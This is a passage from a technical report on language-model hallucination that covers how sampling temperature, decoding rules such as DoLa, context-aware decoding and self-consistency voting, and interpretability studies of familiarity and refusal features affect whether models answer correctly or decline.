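There is also some weak evidence in the other direction. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrote personal documents. A detector found an average of 2.48 problems per document at temperature 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1. The standard deviation exceeded the average at every setting, and the totals imply only 25 documents per setting, so the decrease could easily be chance. With the researchers' full set of safeguards in place, the trend reversed, from 0.12 problems per document at temperature 0 to 0.24 at temperature 1, but these averages represent only three and six problems in total.

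### Why the range and the task matter

The sudden increase at high temperatures makes sense given how many tokens a vocabulary contains. Suppose that at each step one sensible token competes with 100,000 nonsensical ones, and that each of those has a logit 20 points lower. The softmax formula then gives these chances of picking a nonsensical token:

| Temperature | At one step | At least once in 100 steps |
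|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 1.1% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 14% | above 99.9% |

Each nonsensical token is extremely unlikely, but a higher temperature raises the probability of all 100,000 at once. GPT-3.5 showed much the same effect in Renze and Guven's experiment. Its accuracy held steady up to a temperature of 1, then fell rapidly and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent. Experiments at such high temperatures therefore partly measure incoherence, which is a different problem from fluent false statements.

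Lowering the temperature below 1 can't change much if the model already gives nearly all the probability to one answer. In Renze and Guven's data, accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question clustered around 0 and 100 percent. In the earlier invented example, greedy decoding got 11 more of the 100 questions right than sampling did. If the right token had a probability of 0.98 on the 70 easier questions and 0.01 on the 30 harder ones, greedy decoding would get only about one more right.

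Randomness has more chances to cause errors in some tasks than in others. On a multiple-choice exam, a model that reasons step by step can word its steps differently and still choose the same option. In a list of 25 facts, every entry counts separately, and once the model runs out of true answers, any new entry must be false. This probably explains much of the difference between the results of the list experiment and those of the exam.

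Accuracy on a final answer can also stay about the same when the amount of hallucination changes. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, had language models describe molecules in words and then used the descriptions to predict properties such as toxicity. Temperature affected how factual the descriptions were but had only a limited effect on the predictions. Similarly, Renze and Guven's models might have made more false statements in their reasoning at some temperatures without choosing more wrong options.

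### What greedy decoding leaves wrong

Ivgi and colleagues ran most of their experiments with greedy decoding, and false facts were still common. In one experiment, they asked Pythia models about invented subjects, such as a manga artist named "Haru Tanemura". The models never declined to answer. Hallucinations made up about 15 percent of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30 percent of those from larger models. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so today's chat models may decline more often.

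Models also make some errors with high confidence under greedy decoding, as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* documents. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests whether a higher temperature removes such errors. For confident hallucinations by a Mistral model and a Qwen model, the researchers drew ten new answers at each of several temperatures. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82 and 86 percent of the new answers named the same wrong person or thing. At 0.7, the figure was 68 percent for Mistral and 72 percent for Qwen, and fewer than 7.1 percent of the new answers were right. At 1.0, the models repeated the error less often, but their text became incoherent rather than correct.

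This is good evidence that resampling seldom corrects a confident error. The researchers go further and conclude that the errors are stable states in the model's internal representations. The resampling alone doesn't show this, because a wrong answer would repeat whenever its probability was high enough, whatever the reason. The experiment also started from confident errors, so a high rate of repetition is to be expected.

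The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that greedy decoding and low temperatures can also increase hallucination by making a model stick to an early mistake, because each token influences the ones after it. The survey offers no experiment to support this, but an older study tested a similar claim.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. The models usually answered first and explained afterwards. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, then explained that it equals 13 × 745. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 9677 is divisible by 13, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. Across all the questions, this kind of separate check led GPT-3.5 to identify 67 percent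 of its own mistakes and GPT-4 to identify 87 percent.

Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because the model commits to a wrong answer and then makes further false statements to support it. The models made about as many errors at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as at 0, which suggests that greedy decoding was not the cause. Telling them to reason step by step before answering reduced the errors sharply, so the problem was mainly that the models answered before they had done the calculation.

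Reasoning models now do such work before they answer, but early errors can still carry over into the rest of a conversation. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns in every subject except programming. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated about 20 percent of its incorrect references from the first turn (34 of 166). Claude Opus 4.5 repeated about 4 percent (10 of 256), so repeated references can explain only a small part of the rise for some models.

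### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

If a model answers the same question differently each time, the user has some warning that it may be wrong. Semantic entropy measures this variation in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*.

The model first answers the same question about ten times at temperature 1. Another language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. "Oasis" and "It was Oasis" would go in one group, and "Blur" in another. If P(c) is the share of the answers in group c, or their share of the probability, the semantic entropy is

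S = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

If four of the ten answers mean Oasis, three mean Blur and three mean Pulp, S is about 1.09. If all ten have the same meaning, S is 0. In tests on 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, had an AUROC of 0.69.

But S is also 0 if the model answers "Blur" ten times. The test measures disagreement between answers, so it misses an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They exclude consistent errors, such as those a model learned from false training data.

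Whether an error repeats depends partly on the temperature. Suppose a question has two candidate answers and the wrong one has probability 0.9 at T = 1. All ten samples will be wrong 35 percent of the time. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all ten samples will be wrong 88 percent of the time. If the model repeats itself exactly at temperature zero, S is 0 for every question, so the test is useless.

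Raising the temperature doesn't reliably improve hallucination detection. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally left fewer questions on which all the sampled answers had the same meaning, but they did not consistently improve the detectors' AUROC. Some of the added variety was unrelated to hallucination, and the best temperature differed between datasets.

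Detectors that use a model's internal activity showed a clearer trend in one study, where all of them worked better at higher temperatures. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained probes on attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions and used equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers at each temperature. The researchers suggest that hallucinations at high temperatures may have different characteristics from those at low ones. If so, lowering the temperature could leave fewer errors, but ones that are harder to detect.

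### Why temperature zero doesn't always give the same answer

Renze and Guven recommend temperature zero for problem solving because it maximizes reproducibility without reducing accuracy. Reproducibility is a better reason to use temperature zero than reducing hallucination. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, says that a low temperature can reduce variation between runs, but does not treat it as a remedy for hallucination, because associations in the model's parameters may be missing, outdated or incorrect.

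A model's output often varies even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

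The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes its logits from very long sums, so a different order can change their last digits. This usually has no visible effect, but if the top two tokens are almost tied, it can swap their ranking, and the rest of the text continues from a different token.

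The lab found that the model's calculations gave identical results whenever the server processed exactly the same set of requests, called a batch, together. The main cause of the varying answers was therefore not, as commonly thought, that the parallel cores of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable order. Standard software orders its additions differently for different batch sizes, and on a busy server the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment. A user's answer to the same request can therefore change because of other users' traffic.

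To fix this, the lab rewrote three kinds of operation (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix.

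Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace were true and the fix did not make the answer more accurate. If the model had ranked "Boston" first, the same fix would have produced 1,000 identical texts with the wrong birthplace.

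## Decoding rules designed to make answers more factual

Greedy decoding and temperature sampling both use a single set of next-token probabilities from the model. Some decoding rules compare these with a second set, such as the probabilities the same model would give without the user's document. Whether such a rule helps depends on what information the second set adds.

### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

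Factual-nucleus sampling has no second prediction. It is a version of top-p sampling in which p shrinks as each sentence proceeds. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, proposed it because the end of a sentence is more likely to make it false than the beginning. In their example, "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", nothing is false until the last few words. For the t-th token of a sentence, the rule uses

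p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the model samples the first token from the most likely candidates that together hold 90 percent of the probability. This share falls to 81 percent for the second token and is 30 percent from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 90 percent after each full stop.

Lee and colleagues had a model with 1.3 billion parameters continue factual sentences. They then counted the names and other specific entities that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article:

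| Decoding rule | Unsupported names | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, settings above | 42.1% | 7.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling made almost as few errors as greedy decoding, with much less repetition. Its other settings were at best about as accurate as greedy decoding, as expected from a rule that never changes the ranking of tokens. Further training on Wikipedia made a much larger difference. The researchers added the article's title to each sentence and computed the loss only on the second half of the sentence. With the same sampling rule, the share of names that were unsupported then fell from 42.1 to 23.6 percent.

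### How contrastive rules reorder tokens

To move a lower-ranked token into first place, a rule needs a second prediction. Huang gives a general formula that covers many such rules:

s(w) = a·log p_plus(w) − b·log p_minus(w)

Here p_plus is the prediction to trust, p_minus is a reference prediction, and a and b are weights. A token ranks higher if its probability is high under p_plus and low under p_minus. The original version, contrastive decoding, used a large model for p_plus and a small one for p_minus.

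DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", gets the two predictions it contrasts from one model. Normally, a model converts only its final hidden state into token probabilities. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In a 32-layer LLaMA model, the prediction hardly changed after the middle layers for words such as "was", but kept changing until the last few layers for names and dates. The researchers took these late changes as a sign that the upper layers add factual knowledge.

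At each token, DoLa looks through a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose prediction differs most from the final one. It discards all tokens whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. The score of each remaining token is the logarithm of its final probability divided by its earlier one (a = b = 1), and softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. With invented numbers for the question about the Boardwalk club:

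| Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| Oasis | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| Pulp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Tuesday | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | discarded |

Greedy decoding would answer "Blur", but DoLa ranks "Oasis" first because, among the tokens it keeps, the probability of "Oasis" rose most between the two layers. DoLa has to discard improbable tokens because "Tuesday" would otherwise easily rank first.

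If the probability of "Blur" had risen in the later layers instead, DoLa would have favoured the wrong band. Huang notes that such a rise can reflect growing confidence in a mistake as well as a fact. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct misinformation learned in training. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) also objects to using the same earlier layer for every candidate token, since different tokens may need different layers.

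DoLa falls between the two approaches compared in this report. It reads the model's internal layers, as a probe does, but changes only the token scores. It leaves the hidden states unchanged, so it affects later tokens only if it changes which token the model writes. DoLa also adds little decoding time, between 1 and 8 percent in the original tests.

### More true answers or fewer refusals

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to rate each answer separately for truth and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model could score 100 percent for truth by always giving that reply.

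With LLaMA-33B, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7 to 49.1 percent. Informativeness alone rose from 69.0 to 92.4 percent, but truthfulness fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. Subtraction gives the following breakdown:

| | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| False | 37.5% | 43.6% |

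With DoLa, the model declined less often, so it gave more useful answers but also more false ones. The share of "I have no comment" replies fell from 38.1 to 8.2 percent. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the model originally declined to comment. With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the grader marked as false.

Among informative answers, the share of false ones fell from about 54 to 47 percent. DoLa may have improved the answers, or the questions the model had previously declined may have been easier. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

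The smaller LLaMA-7B gives better evidence for DoLa. It declined only 2.9 percent of questions to begin with, so fewer refusals can't explain much of its improvement. Its truthfulness rose from 30.4 to 42.1 percent, and its share of true and informative answers from 26.9 to 40.8 percent. Truthfulness also rose in the 13B and 65B models.

Contrasting LLaMA-33B with the smaller LLaMA-7B instead raised refusals to 62.7 percent. Truthfulness rose to 81.5 percent, but only 36.7 percent of answers were both true and informative. Chuang and colleagues suspect that this happened because the prompt suggested "I have no comment" as a reply and the larger model follows instructions better. Subtracting the smaller model's prediction would then favour that reply. A contrast amplifies whatever differs between two predictions, which here was probably the ability to follow instructions rather than knowledge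 of facts.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models and found little or no improvement in most of them. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the listed answers. One measure, MC2, is the share of the probability that goes to true answers:

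| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The original paper reported a DoLa score of 0.64 for Llama 1 7B. Da Silva and colleagues traced the difference to a scoring error. The original calculation left out the final softmax and summed the raw token scores for each answer, which can favour or penalise an answer because of its length.

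They also questioned the idea behind the method, because the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer in the models they examined. If both rise together, comparing the final layer with an earlier one gives little information about which answer is correct.

However, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) report in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* that DoLa raised MC2 from 48.0 to 56.3 percent in Mistral-7B, where Da Silva and colleagues had found no change, and from 47.5 to 57.7 percent in Gemma-7B. They also tested a version that chooses the earlier layer by comparing attention patterns instead of predictions. This version raised MC2 further in some LLaMA models but made almost no difference in Mistral-7B.

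Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation procedure, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone repeats both studies with the same scoring, it is doubtful that DoLa helps much beyond the first LLaMA models and Pythia. The models in Da Silva and colleagues' study and the six main models in the later study date from 2023 and 2024, so these results may not apply to current models. Da Silva and colleagues also did not repeat the test with written answers, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 grader it requires.

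*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examines models that describe images. It finds that when these models write freely, contrastive decoding helps because it discards improbable tokens, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding, and that the contrast itself contributes nothing. The paper therefore recommends comparing every such rule with greedy decoding as well as ordinary sampling.

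### Contrasting answers with and without a document

Context-aware decoding compares what a model predicts with and without a supplied document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for models that ignore what they have just read. In their example, the document states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that it has won twice. The rule calculates new logits:

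new logit = (1 + k) × logit with document − k × logit without document

The number k sets the strength of the contrast, and k = 0 is ordinary decoding. The contrast raises the score of "Three" because the document makes it more probable, and lowers the score of "Two" because it was the more probable answer without the document.

But the rule has no way to tell whether the document is right. Suppose a document misprints the year of the first Moon landing as 1968. Without the document, the model gives 1969 a probability of 0.9 and 1968 a probability of 0.1. With it, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so greedy decoding still gives the right year. At k = 1, the rule squares each probability with the document and divides by the one without it:

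- 1969: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4
- 1968: 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

After rescaling, the wrong year has a probability of 0.8. The new answer is false, but it agrees with the document, so it is not an intrinsic hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definitions.

Shi and colleagues report the same tendency but count it as a success. Their dataset replaces the correct answer in each document with a random name or other entity, and they measured how often the model gave the replacement. For LLaMA-30B, the rule raised this rate from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. With the original documents, it raised the rate of correct answers from 23.8 to 34.0 percent. The rule helps when the document is reliable, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat a document's mistakes.

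The rule also improved summaries, raising LLaMA-30B's factual consistency score on one set of news articles from 76.8 to 87.8. Part of this gain could be a temperature effect. If the model has no preference between tokens without the document, the second term in the formula is the same for all of them. The rule is then equivalent to a temperature of 1/(1 + k), or about 0.67 at the k = 0.5 used for summaries. Shi and colleagues compared these summaries with ordinary top-p sampling, so separating the two effects would require a comparison with a lower temperature. The question-answering results don't have this problem, because the rule and the baseline both used greedy decoding.

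Context-aware decoding did not show this advantage in a later test with chat models. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gave the models documents, only half of which contained the answer. In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, context-aware decoding scored worse on answerable questions than putting the document in the prompt, though sometimes only slightly. A fixed k also strengthens the influence of irrelevant documents. An adaptive version, which gives the document less weight when it leaves the model uncertain, did much better.

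### Sampling many answers and voting

Self-consistency voting samples many complete answers and returns the most common one. It needs neither a document nor access to the model's layers. The model must run at a temperature above zero, because otherwise the answers would be identical and the vote would be pointless.

Voting can beat greedy decoding because it compares whole answers. In the earlier example, greedy decoding missed "Oasis", the most probable whole answer, because it picked "The" at the first step. With enough samples at T = 1, "Oasis" would win the vote, but at T = 0.5 it would lose to one of the wrong bands.

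The same thing can happen when a model reasons before answering. Suppose its most probable line of reasoning has a probability of 0.3 and leads to the wrong result, 12. Seven others have a probability of 0.1 each, and all lead to the right result, 15. If greedy decoding follows the most probable line, it produces 12, but 70 percent of samples produce 15. Voting among the samples works well here because different correct methods lead to the same result, while mistakes often lead to different ones.

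When the answer is a single token, voting has no such advantage, because the most common token in a large number of samples is the most probable one, which greedy decoding finds in one run.

Voting by counting identical answers doesn't work for long answers, because they rarely match word for word. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) samples several responses and builds the answer by repeatedly selecting sentences that agree with the other samples. A probe applied to the model's hidden states could also replace voting as the way to choose between samples.

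Voting fails when most samples share the same mistake. Suppose each sample has a 60 percent chance of being right, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. A vote among 5 samples is right 68 percent of the time, and a vote among 21 is right 83 percent of the time. If each sample has only a 40 percent chance of being right, these figures fall to 32 and 17 percent, so adding samples makes the result worse.

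Common misconceptions are likely to make a model's samples agree on a false answer. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-33B falsely answered that people must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. If most of its samples gave that answer, a majority vote would select it. As Huang points out, agreement between samples from one model is weaker evidence than agreement with a reliable outside source, because the samples all draw on the same memory.

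### Adding an option to abstain

None of these rules is designed to make the model decline when it has no usable information. Kim and colleagues designed contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA) to do this. At each token, the model makes a prediction from each of three prompts: the question alone, the question with a document, and a prompt that tells it to decline if it can't answer. CDA then adds the three sets of logits, using weights that sum to one.

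To set the weights, CDA compares the model's uncertainty on the real question with its uncertainty on a prompt containing only placeholders. The question-only and document prompts each get more weight if they provide useful information beyond the placeholder prompt. The remaining weight goes to the prompt that lets the model decline. In one example, the question-only and document prompts both favoured the wrong name "Andie", but the combined prediction shifted towards declining.

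Kim and colleagues tested four equally common cases, in which the model did or did not know the answer and the document did or did not contain it. An ideal model would therefore answer 75 percent of the questions correctly and decline the other 25 percent. The following figures for Llama 3 8B on one dataset are calculated from the published scores and rounded. The CDA row is for a version that smooths the weights from one token to the next:

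| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Prompt that allows declining | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| Adaptive contrast, no abstention | 62% | 37% | under 1% |
| CDA | 53% | 17% | 30% |

Compared with adaptive contrast alone, CDA gave about 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 9 fewer right ones. Conditional error fell from about 38 to 24 percent, so CDA was not just declining at random. Still, about half of its refusals were on questions it could have answered from memory or the document. The prompt that allows declining produced slightly fewer wrong answers than CDA, but far fewer right ones.

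These results probably make the decision look easier than it is. Like Simhi and colleagues, the researchers left out questions the model got right only some of the time, which are the hardest to sort into known and unknown. CDA also takes roughly twice as much computation as greedy decoding. It assumes every document is factual, so a document with the wrong date can still lead to a confident wrong answer.

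## Experiments on the features that decide whether a model answers

Contrastive decoding with abstention uses a special prompt to make a model decline. Chat models also decline some questions without one, because their developers train them to admit ignorance. Several research groups have looked for internal features that differ between the questions a model answers and those it declines. They then strengthened or removed these features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. If it did, the features help cause refusals.

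### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They took the names of almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess or a failure of recall could put a name in the wrong group.

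Next, they used ready-made sparse autoencoders to see which features were active at the last token of each name. They gave each feature a separation score:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature active on 80 percent of known films and 10 percent of unknown ones scores 0.7, the difference between the two. To find features for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one with the highest minimum score across the four categories. They would therefore choose a feature that scored 0.5 on everything over one that scored 0.9 on films but 0.1 on cities. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

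In the smaller Gemma model, the "known" feature chosen in this way was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The separation was far from perfect on new material. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" feature was active on 53 percent of the titles and the "known" feature on 6 percent. At least 41 percent of the titles activated neither feature. Some of the 283 titles may have appeared in the training data in another context, so the models may have had some knowledge of them.

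The predictability of a name's tokens explains very little of the features' activity. Ferrando and colleagues checked this because famous names are easier to predict. On general web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07.

### Steering with the familiarity features

The autoencoders were trained on the base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same features affect refusals in the chat versions. They asked 100 questions about unknown names and counted the answers that contained common refusal phrases, such as saying the model has no access to the information. They steered the features at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's question.

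Adding the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, for all four types of name. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. For example, the model declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown without steering, but made up an answer when the "known" feature was added.

The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the direction of the "unknown" feature. If v is that direction, with length one, and u is a layer's output, the change is

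u' = u − (u·v)·v

Removing the feature sharply reduced refusals. This result is better evidence of the feature's normal role than the effect of adding it, because removal doesn't push the hidden state far outside its usual range.

The vectors added in the first test were about twice as long as the hidden state. If such a vector is at right angles to the original state, it accounts for four fifths of the new state's squared length. Adding a vector this large in almost any direction could change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength for comparison.

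Stronger steering also had uneven effects. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500, within the range the researchers chose for their tests, it described him as a professional soccer player, although their dataset contained only basketball players. At 1,100, it connected him with baseball. This is a single example, but it shows that steering towards "unknown" can replace one false statement with another.

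The effects were weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already declined most questions about unknown names, so the researchers also tested it on known names. Adding the "unknown" feature increased refusals and removing it reduced them, as in Gemma, but adding the "known" feature did not reduce them.

### Effects on recall

The familiarity features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Each attention layer has several units called heads, and some heads in Gemma's later layers copy facts from a name to the end of the question. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones.

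Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, while adding the "known" feature increased it. They compared each effect with the effects of ten random features. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the named feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction:

| Model | "Known" feature raises attention | "Unknown" feature lowers attention |
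|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the larger Gemma, the second-best "unknown" feature did better, with 9 of 10.

Steering towards refusal may therefore stop the model from stating a fact and also make the fact harder to retrieve, which would matter if the model answered anyway. Steering in the opposite direction makes the heads draw more on the name, but the model has few stored facts about an unknown name.

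### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. This let them trace which features activated or suppressed which others on a particular prompt. The imitation is imperfect, so the traces are only hypotheses. They tested these hypotheses by changing the features in the real model and observing its answers.

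One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name Haiku did not recognise. When given the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, Haiku completed it with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

The apology traced back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any chat prompt switch these on, so declining is the model's default. A group of "unfamiliar name" features strengthens them. When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

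This account differs slightly from the one for Gemma, in which an active "unknown" feature produced refusals. Haiku declines by default, and answers only when something familiar overrides that default.

The same mechanism can explain an error that occurs without intervention. Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. Haiku declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, and none of the "known answer" features was active.

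Lindsey and colleagues changed the features on all four prompts:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features suppressed | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" features activated | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" features activated | An invented answer |
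| A paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" features suppressed | A refusal |

Most of these results fit the proposed mechanism, but the failure to make the model refuse the Jordan question does not. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

The researchers also say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes. The experiments are good evidence that this mechanism exists in Haiku, but they cover too few prompts to show how many of the model's hallucinations it causes.

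### A familiar name is not a known fact

Suppressing the "known answer" features made Haiku decline to name a paper by Karpathy. The experiment does not show whether the model had stored the title of one.

The error suggests that familiarity is an unreliable guide because a model can recognise a person from thousands of documents and still lack the fact a user asks for. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports a similar gap between familiarity and knowledge across languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering with familiarity features still worked, so the features evidently operate whether or not the stored association is right.

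Larger models don't necessarily handle plausible names better. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on programming requests that have no correct answer. Some asked for things that are impossible in theory, and others used plausible names of things that don't exist. The larger of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models hallucinated on 26 percent of the theoretically impossible requests, and the smaller on 30 percent. On the requests with plausible names, the rates were 80 and 79 percent. One possible explanation for the high rates is that names built from familiar parts activate a familiarity signal, but the experiment did not examine internal features.

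A better signal would depend on the answer as well as the name, so Ferrando and colleagues ran a separate search in chat models, using only questions that the models answered. They compared each feature's activity just before right and wrong answers. In an earlier two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature was active in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

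This feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model that abstained based on a signal of about this quality could lose half of its right answers, so the feature would be a poor basis for declining on its own. Ferrando and colleagues tested the feature only as a predictor of errors, so it may not cause them.

### Starting a refusal and finishing it

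The trace of Haiku's apology explains only its first token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined whether a model that starts to decline completes the refusal. The test set had 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events that happened after the models' training data ended.

With greedy decoding, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 30 percent of the questions correctly and 51 percent wrongly, and declined 19 percent. It declined only questions about recent events, and got about two thirds of the questions about obscure older topics wrong. Kazei concludes that cues such as a recent year, rather than a lack of knowledge alone, triggered the refusals.

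Such cues could also mislead a probe, which might detect the wording of the question rather than the model's own state. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers given only properties of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. The probes distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers better than the best of these classifiers, by 7 percentage points in Qwen and 16 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance on this test set, though it was larger on two others.

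Kazei then steered Qwen along three directions, one from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder and one from a direct search for the most effective direction. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but adding a vector along any of them, no longer than the hidden state, turned most wrong answers into the opening of a refusal, typically beginning with "As".

When steering made Qwen open its answer with a refusal, the model completed the refusal only about a third of the time and otherwise went back to answering the question. Writing the same opening into the answer without changing the hidden state gave the same rate, so steering Qwen in this way achieved no more than a decoding rule that fixes the first words. Gemma 2 2B completed 87 percent of the refusals it began when the vector added to the hidden state was longer than the hidden state itself, but only 30 to 40 percent when it was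 shorter.

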